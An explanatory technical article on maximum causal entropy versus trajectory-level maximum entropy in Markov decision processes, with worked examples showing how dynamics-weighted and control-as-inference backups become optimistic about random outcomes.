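# Maximum causal entropy and trajectory-level maximum entropy under random dynamics

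## Random outcomes, policies and the principle of maximum entropy

Maximum causal entropy is a principle for choosing how to act at random. Among all the ways of acting that earn a given reward, or that match a record of behaviour, it selects the one whose choices are as unpredictable as possible given what the decision-maker knew when making each one. Trajectory-level maximum entropy, an older principle, spreads probability over entire sequences of events, which include both the decision-maker's choices and the random outcomes in the world. The two principles agree when the world contains no chance, but can lead to opposite actions when it does. Both come from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer people's goals from their behaviour. Brian Ziebart and colleagues published the trajectory-level method in 2008 and the causal one in 2010. Versions of both are now also used in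 reinforcement learning, where a program learns how to act from the rewards it receives.

### Choice and chance

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time t, an agent in state sₜ takes an action aₜ and collects a reward r(sₜ, aₜ). The world then moves to a new state with probability P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ). These transition probabilities are called the dynamics, and the agent cannot change them. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. A finite-horizon process stops after a fixed number of steps T, so the total reward stays finite. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that later rewards therefore don't need to be discounted.

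A policy gives the probability of each action given what the agent has observed so far. In an MDP, the current state is all the agent needs to know about the past, so we can write the policy as π(a|s). *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) adds that the policy may also depend on the time step when the horizon is finite. For example, an investment that takes three steps to pay off is worthless with two steps left.

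One run of the process, from first state to last, is a trajectory τ. Its probability is a long product of alternating terms, and it helps to sort them by who controls them:

p(τ) = [π(a₀|s₀) π(a₁|s₁) …] × [P(s₀) P(s₁|s₀, a₀) P(s₂|s₁, a₁) …]

The agent determines the left bracket but not the right one. Suppose a driver takes the valley road on half of all days, and the road floods one day in ten. The trajectory "valley road, flood" has probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The driver can lower this to zero by never taking the road or raise it to 0.1 by always taking it, but no policy can raise it further. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls these two kinds of randomness choice and chance, and argues that the standard formalism conflates them.

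### Entropy, divergence and Jaynes's principle

Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable a distribution p is:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

With natural logarithms, a fair coin has entropy 0.693, a coin that lands heads one time in ten has entropy 0.325, and a two-headed coin has entropy 0.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution q lies from a distribution p:

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)]

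The divergence of q from p is 0.511 when q is the fair coin and p is the one-in-ten coin. Swapping the two gives 0.368, so the divergence is not symmetric and is not a distance in the usual sense. It is zero only when q and p are the same, and infinite if q gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under p. The divergence of p from the uniform distribution over n outcomes equals log n − H(p), so raising the entropy of p moves it closer to uniform. For the one-in-ten coin, this divergence is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368, as before.

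The physicist Edwin Jaynes turned entropy into a rule of inference. Suppose we know only a few averages of some unknown quantity, and many distributions fit them. In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, Jaynes (1957) proposed choosing the one with the highest entropy because it is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". Gleave and Toyer mention another argument for this choice. If an adversary can pick the true distribution from all those that fit the data, the maximum-entropy distribution is the forecast with the smallest worst-case expected log loss.

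The solution always has the same shape. Let f₁, f₂ and so on be the features whose averages we know, and maximise H(p) while holding those averages fixed and the probabilities summing to one. With a Lagrange multiplier λₖ for each feature and μ for the sum, setting the derivative with respect to p(x) to zero gives

−log p(x) − 1 + Σ λₖ fₖ(x) + μ = 0

so that log p(x) is linear in the features, and

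p(x) = exp(Σ λₖ fₖ(x)) / Z

where Z, the partition function, makes the probabilities sum to one. The exponential comes from the logarithm in the entropy. To see that this is really the maximum, take any other distribution q with the same average features. Because log p is linear in those features, its average is the same under q as under p, and a line of algebra then gives H(p) − H(q) = D(q‖p). A divergence is never negative, so q cannot have more entropy than p.

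Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, gave an example from crystal physics. An impurity atom can sit at any of n sites in a lattice, and past experiments have put the average of cos(kx), a function of its position x, at 0.3. The maximum-entropy distribution is proportional to exp(0.63 cos(kx)), which makes the most probable sites about three and a half times as probable as the least probable ones. Yet the prediction for sin²(kx) is 0.48, close to the 0.50 for an atom that is equally likely to be at any site. Jaynes concluded that the principle gives reliable predictions only for quantities on which the resulting distribution is sharply peaked.

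The derivation does not restrict x, so x can be a whole trajectory, with features summed along it. The multipliers then act as reward weights and the exponent as the trajectory's total reward. Jaynes's atom did not choose its position, but a trajectory combines the agent's choices with outcomes that the dynamics alone determine. The principle does not specify whether the entropy should include both kinds of uncertainty.

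### Why anyone wants a random policy

When an agent sees the full state of an MDP, some deterministic policy is always optimal, as Pitis notes. A random policy's expected return is a weighted average of the expected returns of deterministic policies, so randomising can't raise the maximum and needs some other justification.

In reinforcement learning, policies are made random mostly to encourage exploration. An agent that settles early on one action never finds out whether another was better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, adds that a random policy can keep using several actions that are nearly equally good, and that the entropy term makes optimisation smoother by ruling out nearly deterministic policies early in training. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, wanted policies that learn every good way of doing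 a task, where ordinary methods would learn one. A robot that has learned all the ways of moving forward is well prepared to learn to run or bound.

Researchers who study people have a different reason to use an entropy bonus. A model of a perfect optimiser gives any mistake zero probability, so a single wrong turn in a driver's record can rule out every interesting hypothesis about what the driver wanted. With an entropy bonus, the model represents suboptimal actions as random mistakes and gives every possible record some probability, as Gleave and Toyer explain.

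Suppose the driver's unknown reward is a weighted sum of features such as minutes on the motorway and number of lane changes. Any policy with the same average features as the driver's earns the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. But many policies have those averages, and many reward functions are consistent with the record, so maximum entropy is used to choose among them. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which extends the method to very large populations of interacting agents, justifies this choice in Jaynes's terms, as the least biased explanation of the data.

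### Temperature and soft value

How much reward should an agent give up for randomness? The temperature α fixes the exchange rate. The agent maximises the expected sum, over time, of

r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ))

where the entropy is that of the policy in the state at hand. Haarnoja and colleagues, who use this objective, remark in passing that it maximises the entropy of the entire trajectory distribution. That is correct when the dynamics are deterministic and false in general.

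Consider a single state, and write Q(s,a) for the value of taking action a there and continuing well. The best trade between value and entropy is

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α), with V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α)

where the sum runs over the actions. V is the soft value, and the operation that yields it goes by the name log-sum-exp. The proof again uses the KL divergence. For any policy whatever, expected value plus α times entropy equals V(s) minus α times the divergence of that policy from the one above, so the best the agent can do is to bring the divergence to zero and collect V(s).

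Take two actions worth 1 and 0:

| Temperature α | Probability of the better action | Soft value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.313 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 7.444 |

At temperature 1, the soft value of 1.313 consists of 0.731 in expected reward and 0.582 in entropy. At temperature 10, it is nearly all entropy. In general, the soft value for n actions lies between the largest action value and that value plus α log n, so it approaches the largest action value as the temperature α falls to zero. The temperature is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. Multiplying both by ten leaves the policy unchanged, which is why Pitis dismisses any claim about the right temperature that doesn't specify the scale of rewards.

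Other formulas would also randomise more when actions are close in value. Pitis derives this one from conditions on choice among three or more actions. The odds between two actions must depend only on the difference in their values, regardless of which other actions are available, and better actions must be more likely. These conditions imply the exponential policy. To derive the soft value as well, he needs a further condition, that the probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed. He grants that this is a strong assumption. Making the odds independent of the other actions also causes a problem when some actions are near-duplicates. If a language model has eleven equally good replies and ten are paraphrases of one another, the formula puts about 91 per cent of the probability on what is really a single reply.

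The entropy bonus can also lead an agent to a bad policy. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example in which an action is any number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a demanding state, where a second action within 0.1 of zero earns a reward of 1 and any other action earns −20. Zero or a positive number leads to a hopeless state, where every action earns −1. The best plan is to choose a negative number and then a number within 0.1 of zero. But at temperature 1, with an integral over actions in place of the sum, the demanding state has a soft value of roughly −0.6 and the hopeless one roughly −0.3, because all actions in the hopeless state are equally good and the agent can randomise freely. Soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm that maximises reward plus entropy, settled on the wrong half of the interval, while PPO,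 an algorithm without that objective, found the right half. Every transition in this example is deterministic, so the problem comes from rewarding entropy at all, and neither trajectory-level nor causal entropy would fix it.

### A gamble

The two principles differ only when outcomes are random, and a single decision is enough to show the difference. An agent at a starting state has two actions. The safe action always leads to a state worth 1. The risky action leads to a state worth +5 with probability 0.1 and to a state worth −5 with probability 0.9. The episode then ends. The temperature is 1.

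The expected reward of the risky action is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4, so an agent that maximizes only expected reward always takes the safe action. An agent that is also rewarded for entropy will sometimes take the risky one. How often it does so depends on the value Q that it assigns to the risky action. The agent computes Q with a backup, a rule that derives the value of an action from the values of the states that may follow it. Only one state can follow the safe action, so its Q is 1. The risky action can lead to two states, so we have to choose how the backup combines their values, +5 and −5.

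The obvious way to combine the outcomes is to average their values, so that the small chance of +5 counts by its probability, 0.1. Weighting it by 0.1 × e⁵ instead may seem natural, because exponentials already appear in Jaynes's distribution and in the soft value. But e⁵ is about 148, while e⁻⁵ is about 0.007. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, warns that when outcomes enter a backup through their exponentials, a single very good one can dominate it, even when the others are likely and terrible.

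## Joint, conditional and causally conditioned entropy

If the agent in this gamble tosses a fair coin to pick its action, three trajectories are possible: it takes the safe action (probability 0.5), gambles and wins (0.05), or gambles and loses (0.45). The entropy of these probabilities is 0.856 nats, the nat being the unit of entropy under natural logarithms. The coin toss contributes 0.693 nats, and the remaining 0.163 comes from the gamble's random outcome. Each ending can follow only one of the two actions, so the entropy of the action given the ending is 0.

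The joint entropy of states and actions is 0.856, the causally conditioned entropy of the actions is 0.693, and their ordinary conditional entropy is 0. Only the joint entropy includes randomness in the state transitions. The other two measure the uncertainty left in the actions, with causal conditioning using only the states seen so far at each step and ordinary conditioning using the states from the whole episode.

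### Conditioning on the past or on the whole record

Write S for the whole sequence of states and A for the whole sequence of actions, both numbered from time 1. At each step the agent observes Sₜ and then chooses Aₜ. The chain rule of probability turns the ordinary conditional probability of the actions into a product:

P(A|S) = ∏ₜ P(Aₜ | S, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁)

Every factor contains the whole of S, so even the probability of the first action depends on the last state. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, work instead with the causally conditioned probability

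P(A||S) = ∏ₜ P(Aₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁)

which leaves out all states after time t. If the policy depends only on the current state, each factor is π(Aₜ|Sₜ), and P(A||S) is the product of all the agent's choice probabilities along the trajectory.

In the gamble, if a trajectory ends in a loss, the ordinary conditional probability that the agent took the risky action is 1. It would still be 1 if the agent gambled only once in a thousand episodes, so P(A|S) contains no information about the policy here. The causally conditioned probability of the risky action is the policy's probability of choosing it, which is 0.5 whatever the ending.

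For any fixed sequence of states, P(A||S) is a proper distribution over action sequences. If we sum over the actions from last to first, each factor sums to one, so the total is one.

Each kind of conditioning has its own entropy:

H(A|S) = Σₜ H(Aₜ | S, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁)

H(A||S) = Σₜ H(Aₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁)

Here H(X|Y) means the entropy X still has, on average, once we know Y. In an MDP the terms of H(A||S) reduce to H(Aₜ|Sₜ), the average entropy of the policy in the states the agent visits. The entropy bonus in the objective for random policies is therefore causal entropy. When rewards are discounted, Gleave and Toyer discount these terms at the same rate, so randomness in later actions counts for less.

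### Channels with feedback

The double-bar notation comes from communication engineering. A sender feeds symbols X into a noisy channel, and a receiver gets symbols Y. Claude Shannon's measure of how much information one sequence carries about the other is the mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X). Mutual information is symmetric, so it can't show which sequence influences which. This is a problem when there is feedback, meaning the sender can see what the receiver got and adjust the next symbol.

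Permuter gives an extreme case in *FSCs with and without feedback via directed information*. Let Y be a series of fair coin tosses, and let each X be a copy of the previous toss. Over n steps the mutual information is n − 1 bits, close to the maximum of one bit per step. If X were the input to a channel and Y its output, the channel would look almost perfect, although the input has no effect on the output and all of the dependence comes from feeding earlier outputs back into the input.

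Hans Marko was the first to measure the two directions separately. He treated a conversation as two random processes that influence each other, and he tried the theory on the behaviour of a pair of monkeys, as Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, recount. For each direction he asked how much the past of one process helps to predict the next symbol of the other, beyond what that other process's own past already reveals. James Massey turned this into a sum over a finite sequence in 1990 and called it directed information:

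I(X→Y) = Σₜ I(X₁, …, Xₜ; Yₜ | Y₁, …, Yₜ₋₁)

Massey described his formula as a slight modification of Marko's. According to the online notebook *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* (2021), Marko took a long-run limit and used only strictly earlier symbols of X, while Massey also included the current symbol. In the coin example, the directed information from X to Y is zero, as it should be. Massey also proved that the capacity of a channel with feedback, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably, can't exceed the maximum directed information per symbol.

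Gerhard Kramer, whose 1998 doctoral thesis was about channels with feedback, introduced causal conditioning. In his notation, directed information is I(X→Y) = H(Y) − H(Y||X), which is the formula for mutual information with H(Y||X) in place of H(Y|X).

The difference between the two can affect how fast a gambler's wealth grows. Suppose a gambler receives a tip before each horse race. Tsur and colleagues report that the directed information from the tips to the results, divided by the number of races, is the amount by which the tips can raise the growth rate of the gambler's wealth. If the gambler received the whole season's tips before the first race, this amount would instead be the mutual information divided by the number of races. The mutual information is at least as large as the directed information, because a later tip may also carry information about an earlier race.

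### Splitting the joint entropy

As before, we can sort the factors in a trajectory's probability into the agent's and the world's. The agent's factors multiply to P(A||S), and the world's multiply to

P(S||A) = ∏ₜ P(Sₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁)

where each state is conditioned on earlier actions only, because the agent chooses Aₜ after Sₜ has occurred. So P(A,S) = P(A||S) P(S||A). Taking the negative logarithm of both sides and averaging over trajectories gives

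H(A,S) = H(A||S) + H(S||A)

The second term is the entropy of the environment. In an MDP, it is the entropy of the starting state plus H(Sₜ|Sₜ₋₁,Aₜ₋₁) for each later step. If the starting state is fixed and the dynamics are deterministic, this term is zero and joint and causal entropy are equal. Otherwise they differ, so Haarnoja and colleagues' remark about maximising the entropy of the whole trajectory does not hold in general.

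For the coin-tossing agent, the causal entropy is log 2 = 0.693. The environment adds no entropy when the agent plays safe. When the agent gambles, the environment adds 0.325, the entropy of a coin that lands heads one time in ten. These average to 0.163, so the joint entropy is 0.693 + 0.163 = 0.856, as before.

How much entropy the dynamics contribute depends on the agent, because it decides how often to gamble:

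| Policy | Causal entropy | Entropy of the environment | Joint entropy | Conditional entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 0.693 | 0.163 | 0.856 | 0 |
| Always risky | 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

An agent that always gambles makes no random choices, but its trajectories have an entropy of 0.325. Any rule that rewards joint entropy will therefore reward this agent for randomness that comes from the environment.

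The ordinary split of the joint probability, P(S) P(A|S), doesn't separate the agent from the world, although its entropies also add up correctly (for the coin-tossing agent, 0.856 for the states and 0 for the actions). P(S) depends on the policy, since wins are more common if the agent gambles more often. P(A|S) in general depends on the dynamics, since inferring the action from the outcome by Bayes' rule requires them. In the causal split, the policy appears only in P(A||S) and the dynamics only in P(S||A). This suits the task in *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013), which is to estimate an unknown process from its interactions with a known one.

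### What later states reveal

Causal entropy is never smaller than conditional entropy, so H(A||S) ≥ H(A|S). Both are sums with one term for each action Aₜ, and each term in H(A|S) is conditioned on everything in the matching term of H(A||S), plus the later states. Extra information can't raise entropy on average, because the average reduction is a mutual information, which is an average of KL divergences and therefore never negative. (A single surprising observation can still increase uncertainty.) Each term in H(A|S) is therefore no larger than the matching term in H(A||S), and summing the terms gives the inequality.

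The two splits of the joint entropy also give the size of the gap. Since H(A||S) + H(S||A) and H(S) + H(A|S) both equal H(A,S),

H(A||S) − H(A|S) = H(S) − H(S||A)

The right-hand side is the directed information from the actions to the later states, which measures how much knowing the earlier actions reduces our uncertainty about each new state. For the coin-tossing agent, it is 0.856 − 0.163 = 0.693, which equals the full causal entropy.

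The gap exists because a later state is evidence about the action that led to it. If a car is standing in floodwater in the valley, its driver took the valley road. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the actions affect the states. Suppose losing the gamble now leaves the agent in the same state as playing safe. The coin-tossing agent ends in that state 95 per cent of the time, and the probability that it gambled, given that state, is 0.45/0.95 = 0.474. The conditional entropy rises from 0 to 0.657 and the gap shrinks to 0.036. The causal entropy is still 0.693, because the agent still tosses one fair coin.

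If actions have no effect on later states, the two kinds of conditioning give the same entropy. But in many problems, different actions always lead to different states. For example, a robot on a grid reaches one cell by stepping left and another by stepping right. The states then determine the actions, so H(A|S) is zero for every policy, even one that tosses a coin at every step. It therefore can't be used to choose the most random policy.

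### Labelling a recording and making a choice

Conditioning on the full sequence of states is right for some tasks. Suppose we have a GPS recording of a driver's morning and want to mark the minutes the driver spent looking for a parking space. A car that stops for good at 9:05 was probably looking for a space at 9:03, so later positions help us label earlier minutes. We can use them because the recording is complete before we label anything. Conditional random fields, a standard tool for labelling text and other sequences, assume that the full sequence is available in this way.

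An agent in a stochastic environment may know the probabilities of future states, but it learns which state occurs only after it has acted (*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*). Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, therefore presents maximum causal entropy as a method for settings where relevant information arrives over time.

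If we ignore this, we can write down behaviour that nobody could carry out. Suppose the valley road floods one day in ten, whichever road the driver takes, and the day's record of states ends with whether it flooded. Let P(A|S) describe a driver who takes the valley road on every dry day and the hill road on every flood day. This is a valid conditional distribution, but it requires the driver to know in the morning whether the road will flood that afternoon. Combined with the one-in-ten chance of a flood, it also implies that the valley road never floods when this driver is on it, which contradicts the dynamics.

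Averaging the model over the weather yields a policy that a driver could follow, which is to take the valley road on 90 per cent of days. A real driver with this policy would run into a flood on one in ten of those days, or 9 per cent of all days, while the figure was zero in the original model. Causal conditioning avoids this problem. An agent could follow any choice of P(A||S) without foresight, and multiplying it by the true P(S||A) gives trajectories in which the road floods as often as it really does.

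### What "causal" means

The word "causal" refers to the order of information. Engineers call a filter causal if its output depends only on inputs received so far, and causal entropy is causal in the same sense. The states being conditioned on need not cause the action, and in the gamble the starting state does not influence how the coin lands.

Causal conditioning is nevertheless precisely linked to causation in Judea Pearl's sense, which defines an effect by what happens when someone intervenes to set a variable. *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus* (Raginsky, 2011) shows that causal conditioning gives the same distribution as such an intervention, provided that no hidden common cause affects the variables. If we find the agent in the losing state, we know that it gambled, but if we put it there ourselves, the probability that it gambled is still 0.5. The average KL divergence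 between the action distributions we infer in these two ways is the directed information from actions to states, 0.693.

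## Maximising entropy over whole trajectories

No policy can make an agent win the gamble in more than one episode out of ten, because the dynamics set the odds. A rule that maximises entropy over trajectories may violate this limit, and researchers have used the name "maximum entropy" for at least three rules. The first, which we can call the unweighted rule, ignores the probabilities of the outcomes. The second, the dynamics-weighted rule, uses them as weights, which a large enough reward can override. The third, the joint-entropy bonus, leaves them unchanged and rewards the agent for the randomness they produce. The temperature is 1 throughout this section, and dividing the rewards by α first covers any other temperature α.

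### Counting every possible trajectory

Let us apply Jaynes's derivation to trajectories, leaving out those that the dynamics make impossible. The maximum-entropy distribution with given average features is then

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

where R(τ) is the total reward of the trajectory. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived this distribution for deterministic worlds. There it causes no trouble, because the agent can produce any possible trajectory by choosing the right actions.

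The unweighted rule applies the same formula to a random world. We can find its policy by working backwards from the end. Let Z(s) be the sum of exp(remaining reward) over every way of continuing from state s. Each continuation starts with an action a, collects r(s,a) and moves to some next state s', so

Z(s) = Σₐ exp(r(s,a)) Σ Z(s')

where the inner sum runs over every s' that has a non-zero probability after a. Taking logarithms, with V(s) = log Z(s), turns the sum over actions into the usual soft value and gives each action the value

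Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log Σ exp V(s')

The backup treats the next state exactly as the soft value treats an action, as though the agent could choose both. It doesn't include the transition probabilities.

In the gamble, both actions have r = 0 and the end states are worth 1, +5 and −5. The risky action is therefore worth log(e⁵ + e⁻⁵), or 5.00005, and the safe action is worth 1. The agent gambles with probability 0.982, and would do so with the same probability if the chance of winning were one in a million. The distribution also gives the winning trajectory a probability of 0.982, nearly ten times the highest probability any policy can achieve. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) points out that, more generally, when the dynamics are random, the maximum-entropy distribution over paths may not factor into a policy times the true dynamics, in which case no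 agent can generate it.

The unweighted rule also makes the agent seek noise. Suppose we replace the gamble with an action that leads to one of ten states, each worth 1, the same as the safe state. The two actions are equally good, but the new one gets the value 1 + log 10 = 3.303, and the agent chooses it 91 per cent of the time. Describing the world in more detail can produce the same preference. If an action always leads to the same place, and we also record which of ten songs is on the radio when the agent arrives, one next state becomes ten and the value of the action rises by 2.303.

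### Weighting trajectories by the dynamics

The obvious correction is to multiply each trajectory's weight by its probability under the dynamics:

P(τ) ∝ P(s₀) P(s₁|s₀,a₀) P(s₂|s₁,a₁) … × exp(R(τ))

This is the dynamics-weighted trajectory distribution. Textbooks still teach it under the heading of maximum entropy. For example, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) starts from the entropy of the trajectory distribution and adds the dynamics when it covers stochastic environments.

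However, this distribution maximises a relative quantity rather than the joint entropy of states and actions. Ordinary entropy measures closeness to a uniform distribution, so Jaynes's principle in effect starts from the uniform distribution. We can instead start from p₀, the distribution of trajectories when an agent picks its actions uniformly at random and the world follows its true dynamics. If we maximise expected reward minus the divergence D(q‖p₀), the same Lagrange calculation as before gives q ∝ p₀ exp(R). When every state offers the same number of actions, the uniform action probabilities contribute the same factor to every trajectory and cancel.

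Ziebart and colleagues derived the dynamics-weighted distribution differently, as an approximation. In their derivation, one random draw before the episode begins fixes the next state for every action the agent could take. Given the draw, the world is deterministic and the formula exp(R)/Z applies. Averaging over all possible draws, weighted by probability, gives a distribution over paths. This average usually takes too much computation, so Ziebart and colleagues assumed that the randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour and that Z is the same for every draw. With Z constant, the average reduces to the dynamics-weighted distribution.

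The gamble breaks this assumption badly, because Z is e⁵ + e = 151.1 if the roll is a win and e⁻⁵ + e = 2.7 if it is a loss. The exact average gives the risky action a probability of 0.100, while the approximation gives 0.845. But the exact version is no better as a model of an agent. Its agent gambles on 98 per cent of winning rolls and 0.2 per cent of losing ones, as if it knew the roll before choosing, like the driver who knew in the morning whether the valley would flood. Neither problem affected the study for which Ziebart and colleagues developed the method, because they modelled the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh on a road network that they treated as deterministic.

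The backup follows as before, now with each next state weighted by its probability:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log Σ P(s'|s,a) exp V(s') = r(s,a) + log E[exp V(s')]

For the risky action, the average of exp V is 0.1 × 148.4 + 0.9 × 0.0067 = 14.85, and its logarithm is 2.698. The agent takes the risky action with probability 14.85/(14.85 + 2.72) = 0.845.

Weighting by the dynamics removes the noise-seeking. If an action leads to ten states that are each worth 1, the average of exp V is e, its logarithm is 1, and the action has no advantage over the safe one. Recording the song on the radio has no effect either. The optimism remains, because the average is still taken over exp V rather than V.

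### Optimality variables

Levine derives the same distribution from Bayes' rule. Add to each time step a variable Oₜ that can be 1 ("this step was optimal") or 0, and let its probability depend on the reward:

P(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) = exp(r(sₜ, aₜ))

A probability can't exceed 1, so no reward may be positive. We can arrange this by subtracting the largest possible reward from all of them. (Levine also gives an equivalent version with unnormalised weights, which doesn't need the restriction.) Suppose that an agent chooses its actions uniformly at random, and that we learn that every step was optimal. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent followed a given trajectory is then proportional to the trajectory's prior probability times the probability that all its steps were optimal. The first factor comes from the dynamics, and the second is a product of exponentials, which equals exp(R(τ)).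 Inferring the agent's behaviour in this way gives the dynamics-weighted distribution, which is why the approach is called control as inference.

To get a policy, Levine computes backward messages. The message β(s,a) is the probability that every step from now to the end is optimal, given that the agent is in state s and takes action a. At the last step it equals exp(r(s,a)). At earlier steps,

β(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)) Σ P(s'|s,a) β(s')

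where β(s') is the average of β(s',a') over the actions available in s'. By Bayes' rule again, the probability of action a in state s, given that all the remaining steps are optimal, is β(s,a) divided by the sum of β(s,a') over all actions. Taking logarithms gives the exponential policy with Q = log β(s,a), and the recursion becomes the backup with log E[exp V]. The only difference is that averaging over actions in place of summing lowers each V by the logarithm of the number of actions. This shifts all the action values equally and leaves the policy unchanged, provided that every state has the same number of actions and the horizon is fixed.

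We can check this on the gamble. Subtracting 5 leaves rewards of 0 for a win, −10 for a loss and −4 for playing safe, so the probabilities of "optimal" are 1, 0.000045 and 0.0183. Gambling is optimal with probability 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.000045 = 0.10004. Given that the outcome was optimal, the probability that the agent gambled is 0.10004/(0.10004 + 0.0183) = 0.845.

This inference is correct. If an agent chose its action by tossing a fair coin, and we then saw a lamp light up that lights with these probabilities, we should be 84.5 per cent confident that the agent had gambled. The mistake is to treat this probability as a reason to gamble, which is like buying a lottery ticket because every lottery winner bought one.

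The lamp also shows why large losses have so little effect. A loss of 5 already makes the probability of "optimal" almost zero, and a larger loss can't lower it much further. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 5, the expected reward of the risky action would fall from −4 to −899.5, but the probability of taking it would fall by less than 0.0001.

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) uses the same kind of variables for robots whose users can show examples of a desired result but can't write down a reward. When a user wants an event to happen at every step, such as a unicycle staying upright, the reward is the logarithm of the event's probability. The derivation leads to the same backup. Fu and colleagues warn that this backup is optimistic about the dynamics and risk-seeking, and they derive a second version of each method for random dynamics.

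### The altered dynamics

Learning that every step was optimal changes what we should believe about the agent's action. It also changes what we should believe about the world. Given s and a, the probability of moving to s' and then having only optimal steps is proportional to P(s'|s,a) β(s'). Dividing by the total over all next states gives

P(s' | s, a, all optimal) = P(s'|s,a) exp V(s') / E[exp V(s')]

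These altered dynamics multiply each outcome's true probability by the exponential of its value and rescale so that the total is one. If only one next state is possible, the ratio of exponentials is 1 and the probability stays the same. Otherwise, probability moves from bad outcomes to good ones. Levine notes that the distribution of the starting state shifts in the same way, so if the start is random, the model also makes good starting states more likely than they really are.

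In the gamble, the altered probability of winning after the risky action is 14.841/14.847, or 99.96 per cent, while the true probability is 10 per cent. The next table compares the trajectories the model predicts with those that result when an agent follows the model's policy in the real gamble.

| Trajectory | Probability under the model | Probability when an agent follows the policy |
|---|---|---|
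| Plays safe | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| Gambles and wins | 0.845 | 0.085 |
| Gambles and loses | 0.0003 | 0.761 |
| **Expected reward** | **4.38** | **−3.23** |

The two columns show the agent gambling equally often, but they differ on everything that happens afterwards. Gleave and Toyer point out that a high enough reward can make a trajectory almost certain under the model, however unlikely its transitions are.

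### A price for good luck

Levine gives another reading of the same mathematics. The agent behaves as if it could change the dynamics as well as its own actions, but had to pay for every departure from the true ones. To see this, let q be any distribution over next states. Then

E_q[V(s')] − D(q‖P) = log E[exp V(s')] − D(q‖q*)

where q* stands for the altered dynamics, P for the true ones, and E_q for an average under q. The left-hand side is what the agent would get by replacing P with q and paying the divergence as a fee. The best choice makes the last divergence zero, so q should equal q*, and the agent then gets log E[exp V(s')], which is exactly the term in the backup. The argument is the same as the one for the soft value, with outcomes in place of actions.

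In the gamble, the agent could accept the true odds, which carry no penalty and give an expected value of −4. If it changes to the altered odds, the expected value rises to 4.996, and subtracting the penalty of 2.298 leaves 2.698, the value we found before. The penalty is close to log 10 = 2.303, the penalty for making a one-in-ten outcome certain.

The optimism is most dangerous when a disaster is unlikely, where the penalty is lowest because ruling out the disaster only means making a likely outcome certain. Consider an action that yields 2 with probability 0.99 and −1,000 with probability 0.01. Its expected reward is −8.02. The penalty for ruling out the disaster is −log 0.99, or about 0.01, so the backup values the action at about 1.99 and the agent prefers it to a certain reward of 1. Levine likewise concludes that an agent with even slight influence over the dynamics would use it to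 remove the rare, terrible outcomes of risky actions.

Gleave and Toyer use a similar example, simplified from Ziebart's thesis. An agent can reach its goal by a safe route in two steps, or try a shortcut that succeeds half the time and otherwise leads to a state with a reward of −100. In the dynamics-weighted model, the 50% chance of success has the same effect as subtracting log 2 = 0.69 from the reward of the successful shortcut. If the agent discounts later rewards heavily enough, arriving a step early gains more than that, and the model predicts that the agent will take the shortcut, even though the safe route has the higher expected return at any discount.

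*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes the linearly solvable MDPs studied by Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and Emanuel Todorov, in which a controller can change the probabilities of the next state. The controller is penalised by the KL divergence between the new probabilities and those of the passive dynamics, which govern how the system moves when left alone. The best controller multiplies each passive probability by exp V(s') and rescales, which is the same formula as for the altered dynamics. The formula is optimistic when we apply it to dynamics that the agent can't influence, but not here, where the controller really does change the probabilities. Levine avoids the optimism by holding the dynamics fixed and letting only the policy vary, which replaces log E[exp V] with a plain average of V.

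### Rewarding the randomness of the world

The joint-entropy bonus also keeps the dynamics fixed. The agent chooses a policy, the world responds with its true probabilities, and the agent is scored on expected reward plus the joint entropy H(A,S) of the resulting trajectories. Besides the causal entropy of the actions, this includes the entropy of every transition. So the agent receives an extra reward of H(P(·|s,a)) whenever it takes action a in state s, and

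Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + H(P(·|s,a)) + E[V(s')]

The last term is an ordinary average, because neither the agent nor the model can shift the odds.

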